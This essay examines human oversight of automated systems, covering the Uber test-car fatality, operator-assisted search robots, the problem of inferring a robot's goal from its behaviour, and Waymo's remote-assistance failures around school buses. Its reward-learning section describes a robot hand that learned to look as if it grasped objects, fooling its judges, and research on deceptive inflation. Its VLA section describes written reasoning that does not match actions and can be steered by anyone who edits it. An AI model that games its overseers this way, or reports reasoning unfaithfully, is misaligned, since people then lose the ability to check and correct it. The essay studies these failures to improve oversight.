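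The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which means monitoring a system too little because it rarely fails. She had completed the test route 73 times with the automation on, and research reviewed in the NTSB's report found that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom have them. Fading vigilance does not explain her distraction well. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, and she had been handling something in the console before she left Uber's premises. The report also cites two crashes of cars with partial automation, which steers and follows traffic while the driver must watch the road. The NTSB had found that the drivers in both crashes, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018, were inattentive and relied too much on the automation.

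About 19 minutes before the crash, the same operator took control 3 seconds after an alert that the automation was disengaging. That was a routine handover, and she might have been quicker in an emergency. Still, 3 seconds is longer than the 2.5 seconds that Volvo's warning would have given her, and Uber's alert gave her only 0.2 seconds.

Even an attentive operator might not have seen Herzberg until the car reached the straight, 3.9 seconds before impact, because drivers going round a bend don't usually look far outside their own lane. The NTSB calculated that full braking within 1.9 seconds of that point, or within 3.5 seconds of the first radar detection, would have stopped the car in time. It concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced the impact.

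Those figures look too low. They roughly equal the time to impact minus the 2.1 seconds the car takes to stop, but a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would have covered at full speed. Allowing for this, the operator had about 2.6 seconds to respond after the car left the bend, or 4.2 seconds after the first detection. An operator who saw Herzberg as the car left the bend and responded in 2.5 seconds would have only just stopped in time.

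Whether the operator could have acted in time depends heavily on how early Herzberg was visible. Four days after the crash, at the same time of night, a police officer drove the same car towards a colleague standing at the roadside with a bicycle and saw her from 194 m away. The test shows that the street lighting was good enough to see a person at that distance, but not when an ordinary operator would have noticed Herzberg, because the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew that his colleague would be there.

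### The company behind the operator

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and the state prosecuted her. The NTSB also found that Uber had contributed through weak risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against their complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there, probably while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

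Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave the recording job to the driver, using a simpler tablet, which let the company run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, including Cruise, used two people. The NTSB pointed out that Uber's driver had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had nobody beside her to notice a hazard or remind her of her job.

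Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine and retrained nine. Managers usually checked recordings only after someone reported a problem, so the real number of violators may have been much higher. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in late 2017.

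The unit's rules allowed operators to drive for up to four and a half hours without a break, nine times Bainbridge's half-hour limit for watching a source of information where little happens. The unit had no safety department and no formal safety plan.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. A camera sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. The company limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two, and cut the top speed from 45 to 25 mph. On the assumptions above, the lower speed reduces the distance needed to stop from about 79 m to 37 m. It reduces the warning the operator needs only from 3.9 seconds to 3.3, because most of that time is the operator's response.

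We can't infer how often attentive operators succeed from one crash with a distracted operator. Uber's wider record doesn't give a success rate either, because it leaves out collisions that operators prevented. The NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving the company's test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In one, the operator steered away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car, which was probably the better outcome.

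### Search robots with and without an operator

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) compared the two in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, which covers 16 missions based on a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams of robots explored an unfamiliar course looking for objects such as ropes, drills and a mannequin that represented a survivor. Four of the missions were cave runs that the researchers analysed afterwards, without a comparison group.

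The other 12 formed six pairs, all run at an outdoor test site in Brisbane. In each pair, an expert operator first ran a half-hour mission with three or four robots and could redirect or steer them at any time. The same operator then watched the robots search the same course on their own. In both kinds of run, the operator checked the objects the robots reported, because the detection software raised many false alarms. The table gives the number of objects found out of 16, counted from the results for each mission.

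| Course | Pair | Operator could intervene | Robots on their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | B | 16 | 13 |
| 2 | A | 14 | 7 |
| 2 | B | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | A | 15 | 14 |
| 3 | B | 16 | 16 |
| All | | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues report 81 objects found in the autonomous runs, which seems to include two found after time had run out. With or without those two, most of the operators' advantage comes from one pair. On the second course, an added obstacle left a narrow gap leading to the area beyond, and the robots on their own made little progress there. One got through the gap and then stopped because its software generated no further task. The operator said afterwards that a short push or a couple of waypoints would have been enough. In three of the six pairs, being able to intervene made no difference to the number of objects found.

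There were only two operators, each with about 100 earlier missions, so the results are weak evidence of how ordinary staff would perform. These experts sent robots to parts of the course that the software had neglected, steered them through tight spaces, and kept them away from ground where they would probably fall. During one autonomous run, an operator saw a four-legged robot walk into a grassy area where it later fell, and said he would have moved it if he had been allowed to.

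One operator could protect his robots because he knew the site. One area had large rocks with gaps between them, and he said the robots' map was too coarse to show that a foot might get stuck there. He added that in an unfamiliar place he wouldn't know enough to protect the robot. Other dangers didn't appear on the screen at all. When a robot's motor failed, the operator found out only when he got round to that robot and saw that it hadn't moved. After another mission, an operator said there had been no danger "as far as I know".

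When the robots struggled, the operators often let them keep trying. At one tight doorway, the operator took over only after the robot had made several attempts. They had good reason to wait, because an operator steering one robot by joystick can't attend to the others. Also, during an earlier cave run, operators who distrusted the software took manual control, and the robots rolled over and were damaged.

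Watching the autonomous runs also made the operators trust the robots more, and they said they would intervene less in future. That was reasonable given the scores, but such trust can lead to complacency. Robinson and colleagues note that greater autonomy may have weakened the operators' awareness of what was happening.

The operators had far more time than anyone in a test car. When they could intervene, they looked at the picture an average of 1 minute 43 seconds after a robot detected an object. That delay does little harm when the object is a helmet on the ground. A stuck robot also stays where it is, so an operator who notices it after two minutes can still help.

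For hazards that developed faster, the experiment relied on observers with emergency stops, who followed every robot, even in the "autonomous" runs. The team counted three safety events in those runs and two in the runs with an active operator, too few to show a difference. One operator said that he didn't concentrate much on safety because he knew the observers were watching the robots. Each observer stood within sight of a single robot, while he was indoors with three or four on a screen.

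## Can an operator see that the goal itself is wrong?

Each observer in Brisbane could stop a robot that was about to fall, because a fall is easy to recognise from a few metres away. A wrong goal can be much harder. Even an operator who is rested, follows a delivery robot on foot and has all day to think about each run can't look at the goal directly. They have to work it out from what the robot does, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour.

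### Two goals, one route

Suppose one delivery robot loses points for driving close to people, as its maker intended, and another, like the robot that squeezed past the school gate, does not. On an empty pavement they take the same route, so an operator could watch either robot for a week of quiet mornings without learning which one it was.

Say that the pavement is crowded on one run in 200. On half of those runs the second robot visibly drives too close to somebody, and on the other half people step aside or the shortest route happens to give them room. The chance of a visible sign on any one run is 1/200 × 1/2 = 1/400, so the first sign takes 400 runs on average. An operator who watches 100 runs sees at least one sign with probability:

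1 − (399/400)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22

To raise that to 95%, the operator would have to watch about 1,200 runs. At 20 minutes each, that is ten 40-hour weeks.

The operator also has to interpret the sign. A robot with the right goal sometimes passes too close too, for instance because its software misjudges a distance. Suppose this happens once in 2,000 runs, a robot with the wrong goal does it five times as often, and the operator starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the goal is wrong. By Bayes' rule, one close pass raises that chance to about 21%. A one-off mistake is still more likely, and a sensible operator would report it as one. A second close pass soon afterwards raises the chance to about 57%. A hundred runs without incident lower the original 5% only to about 4%.

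Pooling operators' reports helps. A fleet that makes 2,000 runs a day would produce about five close passes daily. If 20 operators share the monitoring, each sees about one every four days, so the pattern is clear only to someone who reads all their reports.

The company could also test the robot in a staged crowd. If half of crowded runs look wrong, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of ten test runs will. But someone would have to suspect that crowds matter before staging one, and a designer who suspected that would probably have included people in the score.

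### What the camera leaves out

An operator watching a screen sees less than one standing on the pavement, and looking harder may not help. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017) describes training simulated robots without writing reward functions for them. People compared short clips of behaviour and picked the better one, and software worked out a reward function that fitted their choices and trained the robot to maximise it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 of these choices, which took a person less than an hour to make.

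In another task the robot had to grasp an object. It learned instead to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it, and the judges approved. Training reinforced whatever won approval, without any intent in the software to deceive. In a flat image from one viewpoint, a hand in front of an object looked much like a hand around it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

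*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this kind of failure mathematically. In its model, the judge sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and scores the behaviour according to that belief. If the training software treats the judge as having seen everything, it maximises how good the behaviour looks to the judge.

In an invented example, a cleaning robot earns 10 points if the dust is gone and loses 5 if the dust is under the sofa, where the camera can't see it. It also loses points for the time it takes: 3 for vacuuming, 1 for pushing the dust under the sofa, and 5 for vacuuming and then holding the full dustbin up to the camera. When the floor looks clean, the judge suspects to some degree that the dust is under the sofa, but draws no conclusion from how long the job took.

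| Behaviour | True score | Score from a judge with 10% suspicion | Score from a judge with 40% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | 7 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Push dust under the sofa | −6 | 7.5 | 3 |
| Vacuum and show the dustbin | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The trusting judge trains a robot that hides dust, while the suspicious judge trains one that wastes time proving it has done the job. No level of suspicion leads to plain vacuuming, the best behaviour, because hiding the dust looks the same to the judge and takes less time.

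Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that if training on a partial view settles on a worse behaviour than the best one, and the best one does not look equally good to the judge, at least one of the two must occur. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the judge. The main step is short:

judge's score = true score + overestimate − underestimate

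Training settles on a behaviour that the judge scores higher than the best behaviour, although its true score is lower. So the judge overestimates this behaviour more than the best one, or underestimates it less.

Training that accounts for exactly what the judge believes can avoid some of these errors, but not all. The judge with 10% suspicion values a clean-looking floor at 8.5 points, which is 0.9 times the value of removing dust plus 0.1 times the value of hiding it. Values of 10 and −5 give that total, but so do 8 and 13, which would make hiding dust the better behaviour. If the judge scores only clean-looking floors, further scores can't show which pair is right. Scoring a run that ends with the full dustbin in view would show which is right, because the judge would know the dust was gone and score its removal alone. Lang and colleagues compared ordinary training with training that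 allowed for the judge's limited view on two tiny simulated tasks, in which an assistant installs software and a simulated judge reads only the log. Ordinary training missed the best behaviour in all four versions of the tasks. Training that allowed for the judge's limited view found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose that software should treat a judge's approval as approval of what the judge thought had happened. In the robot hand's case, approval would count as evidence that people like grasping. This requires a good model of the judge's beliefs, which they suggest building from a large pretrained model. Their paper is theoretical, so it is an open question whether the belief model would be accurate enough.

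These results concern people whose judgements train the robot. An operator who only supervises it does not push its behaviour towards whatever looks good on the screen, but a company that reuses operators' ratings for training does. In both cases, an operator cannot see a fault outside the camera's view, however attentive they are. Lang and colleagues mention one fairly cheap remedy, which is to mix many judgements from a partial view with a few expensive ones from a full view. A delivery company could, for example, send somebody to follow a few runs on foot.

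### Showing people what the robot has learned

A company can pick out revealing moments in advance instead of waiting hundreds of runs for one. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) defines a situation as critical when the robot's choice of action makes a big difference to the result. Software estimates the total reward that would follow each possible action, then compares the best action with the average. On an empty highway, a slight turn of the wheel makes little difference, so the gap is small. When the car in front brakes hard, most actions end badly and the gap is large. People would study how the robot acts in the situations that it treats as critical before deciding whether to use it or when to take over.

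Huang and colleagues first tested how people respond to errors in such a selection. They recruited 72 people online and showed most of them pictures from the video game Pong, each with the move a policy would make. One group saw a flawless set. Other groups saw a set with a wrong move, a harmless moment marked as critical, or an important moment missing. The last group learned only that the policy won 95% of the time. Everyone then rated their trust in the policy and said whether they would take control at each of six test moments.

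Compared with people who saw the flawless set, those who saw a wrong move trusted the policy significantly less. Those whose set lacked an important moment trusted it about as much. They were slightly more willing to take control, but that difference could have been chance. This is bad news for anyone supervising the delivery robot that ignores people, because its main symptom is that the crowd is missing from the situations it treats as critical. Even among people who saw the flawless set, almost half chose to take over at a moment when the policy would have acted correctly.

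The second study used a simulated highway and two policies, one trained for 10,000 rounds and the other for 3,000. The policies crashed about equally often, once per 700 steps and once per 640, but the second failed in a few simple traffic situations that the first could handle. Sixty people saw both policies in one of three ways: a one-minute recording, randomly chosen moments, or ten critical moments. Only the people who saw critical moments were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. They also trusted the better policy more, but that difference was not significant. Compared with the other groups, the people who saw critical moments were less inclined to take control from either policy, including the worse one.

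The software picked the ten critical moments from 10,000 steps of each policy's own driving. If a delivery robot met no crowds while the software was collecting examples, none of its ten moments could show one, whatever its goal. An operator who noticed that crowds were missing would have to ask whether the robot had ever met one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method puts a heavy mental burden on users, who must guess from a few examples what else the robot treats as critical. They also leave open what to do with a policy that performs well in training but has critical moments that look wrong. They suspect that people should not trust it, since it will probably fail in unfamiliar situations.

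A more direct approach is to tell people what the reward function contains. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), by Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah of MIT, compared ways to do this. Stating the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity, but people understood less and reported a higher workload when there were more features. In complex cases, grouping related features into broader categories lowered the workload and helped people understand the reward better than the other indirect methods did.

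Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, measured what such grouping costs. In one experiment, 51 people saw simplified maps of a grid of 25 squares, each with its own reward. The maps merged the squares into between one and eight regions. Participants ranked features by importance and drew the path that they thought would earn the most, and a standard questionnaire measured their workload. The path score compares a person's path with the best and worst possible ones:

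score = 1 − (best − theirs) ÷ (best − worst)

If the best path earns 5 points, the worst −5 and the person's path 3, the score is 0.8.

The worse a map predicted the true rewards, the worse people did. On the two grids the correlations were −0.83 and −0.97 for ranking, and −0.68 and −0.63 for paths. More detailed maps went with a higher workload on one grid (0.53), but the link was weaker and not significant on the other. In a second experiment, 47 people learned which colours earned rewards. Better explanations again improved their rankings, but had no significant link with their paths, which the researchers associate with more complicated pictures. Knowing what a robot is rewarded for and knowing what it will do therefore seem to be partly separate skills. Sanneman (2023) found the same division in *Transparent Value Alignment* when she analysed several measures of how closely a person's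 idea of a reward matches the robot's.

Other kinds of explanation have had modest effects. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, 124 people tried to understand software playing a simple strategy game. Some saw maps of what most influenced the software's choices, some saw bars showing the rewards it predicted, and some saw both. Only the combination significantly improved understanding compared with no explanation.

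These experiments measured whether people understood a reward function, which is easier than noticing that something is missing from it. The full explanation of the delivery robot's reward function is that it loses 1 point per metre and 2 more on grass. An operator could learn that in ten seconds and still not notice that it leaves out people. Grouping makes the omission harder to find, since a category such as "pavement" covers both empty and crowded stretches. An operator who asks for the score of a particular scene, such as a route through a group of children, is more likely to notice it.

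### Robots that write out their reasoning

Some newer robots describe what they are about to do. They run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into motor commands. Reasoning versions of these models first write a few sentences about the scene and the next step, then use that text to choose the movement. Their developers say this lets people check and correct the plan. In an early test by Zawalski and others, revising the text once per run based on human feedback raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

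In that test, the instruction was right and the robot made the mistake. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where the instruction and the model's written reasoning name different objects. The experiment ran the model from *DeepThinkVLA* (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) on ten simulated tabletop tasks that all start from the same scene, so the picture alone does not reveal which task to do. A program swapped object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both, for example changing "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box". Each row below covers 600 attempts, and success always means completing the original task.

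| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 97.3% |
| Right | Wrong object | 76.5% |
| Wrong object | Wrong object | 11.5% |
| Wrong object | Right | 59.3% |

The robot followed neither text completely. The wrong instruction lowered its success rate by 85.8 percentage points, and restoring the right reasoning recovered 47.8 of them, with gains on all ten tasks. An operator can therefore steer the robot by rewriting its reasoning, but not reliably. With the right reasoning restored, the robot turned on the stove in 90% of attempts but put the wine bottle on the rack in only 10%. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that success would end up 5 to 15 points below normal, but it ended up 38 points below.

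The 76.5% figure may overstate the robot's resistance to wrong reasoning, because most of the substitute names referred to objects that were not on the table. Trinh and colleagues looked closely at five attempts with altered reasoning. The robot succeeded in the three where the text named an absent object and failed in the two where it named the cream cheese, which was on the table. In one failure, the instruction in the text was to turn the knob on the cream cheese, and the robot handled other objects until time ran out.

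These results come from one model in simulation, and inserting text by a slightly different route from the model's own may have affected their size. Other models behave differently. Trinh and colleagues cite a test of the robot model GraspVLA in which its reasoning text and its instruction named different tasks. It carried out the task in its reasoning in 94.2% of trials and the task in the instruction in none. An operator therefore needs to know how a particular model responds to edits to its reasoning before relying on them. Anyone else who can write to the reasoning text can also steer the robot, and checks on the operator's instructions won't catch them.

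The model in the test writes new reasoning after every ten movement steps. One sample is just over 50 words, which takes about 13 seconds to read at four words a second. If a robot made 20 steps a second, it would replace the text every half second. An operator could read the reasoning at the start of a task and notice a wrong object in it, but could not keep up while the robot moved.

The robot's written plan may also fail to match the physical outcome of its movements, which *Do What You Say* (2025) calls a faithfulness gap. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) looked for such gaps in a driving model by comparing it before and after extra training that rewarded it for staying close to a human expert's path. An annotator checked the reasoning of both versions in 200 scenes. The extra training often improved the path even where the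 reasoning had stayed the same or got worse. The evidence is weak because it relies on one person's judgements and the groups of scenes differed in size, but it suggests that good driving does not show that the model's explanation is sound.

Foutter and colleagues then trained a second program to check whether the reasoning fits the picture, whether its steps fit each other, and whether the movement fits the reasoning. Rewarding the driving model for passing these checks made its reasoning 4% more consistent than an existing method that also rewards agreement between words and actions. They prove that if the checks are perfect, reasoning that determines the movement must pass them. But reasoning that passes may not determine the movement, because a model can write a consistent explanation and compute its movement another way.

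Even accurate text can leave out what matters. The sample from the tabletop robot describes the stove, the knob and the position of the arm. If somebody's hand were resting on the stove and the robot's goal gave no weight to hands, the same text could still accurately describe how the robot chose its movement.

A stronger test is to change the scene and see whether the movement changes too. In Foutter and colleagues' example, a car changes lane and its text gives a fallen tree as the reason. If that is the real reason, the car should stay in its lane when the tree is gone. They used image-editing software to create rare scenes of this kind, and the model with the extra checks responded to them 1.6 times as well as a leading existing model. The makers of a delivery robot could similarly edit people into its camera images. If the text then mentions the people but the planned route stays the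 same, the operator should judge the goal by the route.

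## How well do remote operators answer a robot's questions?

Most of the time, nobody is watching a given robotaxi or judging its goal by its route. When the car's software meets a situation it can't resolve, it sends a question to a remote assistance centre, where a person spends a few seconds on that car before turning to another. This lets a small staff support a large fleet. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles.

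Remote assistance works only if the car asks when it should, the assistant answers correctly, and someone is free to answer. Since 2025 Waymo's cars have driven past stopped school buses, entered closed freeway lanes and blocked intersections during a power cut. Each case tests a different one of these conditions.

### What happens when a car sends a question

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that reaches a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The exchange runs roughly like this:

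1. The car sends a question, such as which lane the cones close. While it waits, its software goes on driving, and may stop the car if that seems safest.
2. An assistant who is free opens the request and sees live video from the car's outside cameras, along with a 3D picture of what the car has detected. The assistant can rewind the video.
3. The assistant answers the question, marks a lane as closed, tells the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, proposes a path.
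4. The car's software compares the answer with what its sensors now show, and then follows it, delays or rejects it.

In early 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent questions to seven companies that run or test driverless vehicles. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that if nobody answers a request from one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck must still be able to reach safety by itself, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

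Waymo told Markey in a letter that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car usually settles the question before anyone replies. The network accounts for little of the delay. A message typically takes 150 milliseconds one way between a car and the American centres, and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines, where about half the assistants work. After each exchange, the assistant returns to a pool and waits for a request from any car in the fleet.

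### Advice or driving

Tesla's robotaxis also call for help, but its assistants can do more once they connect.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts a session | The car's software | The car's software or a rider |
| Usual help | Answers, lane instructions, suggested paths | Advice, changes of path, short low-speed nudges, system restarts |
| Remote driving | None | A last resort, at up to 10 mph |
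| Where assistants work | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Austin and Palo Alto |
| Assistants on duty | About 70 | Not disclosed |
| Typical one-way delay | 150 or 250 milliseconds | Not disclosed |
| How often cars ask | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Waymo's "none" has one near-exception, a tool that lets a specially trained assistant prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph with its wheels at a fixed angle. Waymo says nobody has used it outside training.

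According to Tesla's letter, an operator may take direct control only after every other option has failed and only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less. Elsewhere, the letter says that the car must be stationary. Direct control lets Tesla move a badly placed car without waiting for a police officer or technician. The speed limit matters because the operator sees the road after a delay. If the network adds 0.3 seconds to the 2.5 seconds that a person needs to respond, a car at 10 mph travels about 14 m before it stops. That is tolerable when moving a car out of an intersection, but at 40 mph the distance would be more than 70 m.

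Waymo's approach avoids this problem by keeping the person out of the control loop. The newsletter Changing Lanes defends remote assistance for this reason and compares it to air traffic control. The companies also argue that bad advice can do little harm, because the car will reject it. Waymo cites a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter that path.

Critics object mostly to how little the companies disclose. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven companies had refused to say how often their assistants help. It also criticised Waymo for employing assistants who hold Philippine driving licences, not American ones. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argued in remarks to Wired, quoted by Futurism, that companies hide the numbers because they would show how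 limited the cars still are.

A high number of requests would not prove her point, because Waymo says its cars ask for help even when they could confidently proceed. A low number would not prove that the cars are capable either, since a car can fail to ask when it needs help. More informative measures would be how often an answer changed what the car did and how often the answer was wrong. Markey asked for the share of sessions that altered a car's driving plan, but nobody supplied it. Waymo probably knows its assistants' error rate, at least for the requests it audits, because it measures their correctness and speed.

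### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, shortly before 8 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended on the driver's side. Texas law requires drivers approaching a bus displaying these signals to stop and stay stopped.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside the Waymo. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another car then passed in the lane to its right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still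 out. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

The software had correctly stopped the car, but the remote assistant's wrong answer set it moving again. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary account does not explain why the assistant said no.

The wording of the question may have contributed to the wrong answer. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so "No" could mean that the assistant was looking at the wrong vehicle or had missed the lights. The assistant may also have answered a different question, such as whether a car on the far side of the road had to wait. Still, anyone who could clearly see a school bus with its stop arms out should have said yes, so the wording could explain the answer only if the assistant also misunderstood or saw something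 else.

The assistant may also have had a poor view. Cars in the lane beside the bus passed between it and the Waymo and may have briefly hidden the stop arms. A quick glance can also miss a flashing light while it is dark. But the assistant should have been able to rewind the video. The bus had its own outside cameras, so investigators may have a much better view than the assistant did.

The passing cars may have misled the assistant in another way. Four had illegally passed the bus before the assistant answered, and somebody glancing at the video could reasonably take moving traffic as a sign that the bus wasn't loading. The assistant could have seen at least some of these cars, but we don't know whether they affected the answer. We also don't know whether the assistant was hurrying because Waymo measures handling time.

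Markey's office asked whether the assistant held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither seems a likely cause. The assistant worked in Michigan, and Waymo's staff with foreign licences are in the Philippines. A delay of a fraction of a second could have mattered only if the bus had just switched on its signals, but several cars had already passed by the time the assistant replied.

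The office also asked why the car followed unsafe advice, which is harder for the companies to answer. A car can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. In Austin the road ahead was physically clear, but driving on was wrong because of what the lights and stop arms meant, which was exactly what the car had asked about. Software can't reliably check the answer to a question it asked because it was unsure. The warning from Shi and colleagues about assistants who declare a blocked-looking road drivable applies here too.

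The car could have given its own evidence more weight. Suppose its software was 95% sure that the bus was loading, which is odds of 19 to 1, and that assistants wrongly say "No" to an active bus once in 50 times and rightly say it to an inactive one 49 times in 50. After a "No", the odds that the bus is loading are:

19 × (0.02 ÷ 0.98) ≈ 0.39

The chance is still 28%, so the car should stay where it is. Waiting would delay the car by perhaps a minute, while driving on could kill a child. If the software had been only 50% sure, a "No" would have cut the chance to 2%, and driving on would be easier to defend. The NTSB has not said how sure the software was, or whether it combines an assistant's answer with its own estimate.

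### A recall that may not have worked

On 17 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, after one drove around a stopped bus near children who were getting off. NHTSA judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened, because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

The Austin school district counted 19 violations. In one, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. According to The Robot Report, five came after Waymo assured the district that new software would solve the problem. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told NPR that the company planned a voluntary recall. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Waymo had found a software issue that contributed to the incidents.

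Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which had already received the new software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the defect as cars stopping, or slowing to a stop, for a bus and then setting off again before it had switched off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. It also mentions features that keep the cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles. A rule for clearing the road may therefore have conflicted with the rule for staying stopped, though the public record doesn't establish this.

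The incident on East Oltorf Street happened about a month after the recall. The district reported another two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a remedy worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix.

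A software update that makes cars wait longer at buses may not prevent violations caused by human error if an assistant can still send the cars on. The NTSB has described an assistant's role only in the 12 January case, so we can't tell how many of the other incidents began with an assistant's wrong answer and how many with the software alone. NHTSA's query is meant to find the causes.

Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, counts two failed fixes and criticises Waymo for refusing the district's request to stop operating while school buses were running. He suggests that the company could have put safety drivers in its cars or used bus-tracking software to avoid the stops. He roughly estimates that Waymo's cars break school-bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. He warns against drawing conclusions about the cause before the NTSB does.

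Waymo says that its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas over 127 million miles. Both figures could be right, because a car can be much safer overall and worse at one rare task. If so, a company can keep its cars away from school buses until the problem is solved, instead of taking every car off the road or accepting the violations.

Koopman points out that the reports came mainly from Austin because its buses carry cameras that record drivers who pass them. The assistant had no reason to report a mistake, because someone who believed the bus was inactive would have seen nothing wrong when the car drove on. Waymo checks samples of its assistants' work, but the cameras gave the district evidence that didn't depend on Waymo.

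### Cars that may not have asked

The car in Austin sent a question, but software that is confidently wrong may not, and nobody is watching to catch the error. Waymo's letter says that its assistants do not monitor cars with the expectation of spotting when to step in. Tesla's assistants likewise watch a queue of requests and can't connect to a car at will.

In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles after several failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California in April and May. It had also paused freeway rides. One passenger, Elliot Slade, said his car sped up as it drove through a construction zone with signs, lights and police ahead.

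The problem came back after Waymo resumed freeway service. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. A fourth tried to pass highway patrol cars during a traffic break on Interstate 280. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains that in a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back from a hazard ahead.

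On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo also suspended freeway service in other states, and on 20 November it issued another recall over closed freeway lanes and over intersections where people direct traffic by hand.

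It is not public whether any of these cars asked for help. The DMV and Waymo statements quoted by CBS News and the Los Angeles Times do not mention remote assistance. Slade's account of a car speeding up suggests that its software did not register uncertainty, but it is one frightened passenger's impression. It's also possible that some cars asked and an assistant told them to proceed, as in Austin. The remedy depends on which happened. Better training for assistants would not have helped if the cars never asked, and having cars ask more often might have led to more wrong answers if assistants were already giving them.

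If a car's software sends a question in 30% of the closures that it would otherwise drive into, perfect assistants can prevent at most 30% of the entries. When three cars entered the same closure, someone who saw the first go in could have warned the others, if they were still far enough behind. But that requires a person or a program to look for trouble that no car has reported.

A passenger can sometimes do this, and Tesla lets riders call an assistant. But many robotaxis are empty, including the one in Austin and one that hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the child ran out between cars queuing in the opposite lane. The Waymo was braking and moving at 17 mph when it hit her, and she reported minor injuries. The report mentions an assistant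 only after the collision, when one called the emergency services and then directed the car to the kerb.

Waymo intends the system to work this way, since its letter says that requests for assistance aren't meant to help avoid a collision. In Santa Monica the car stopped in its lane and moved only after the child had walked to the kerb, which was a better order of events than in the Cruise crash, where the car began to pull over with a woman underneath it. But Waymo's letter also says that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision "with or without" confirmation from an operator, so it is unclear what the software checks before moving.

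### How many cars can one person look after?

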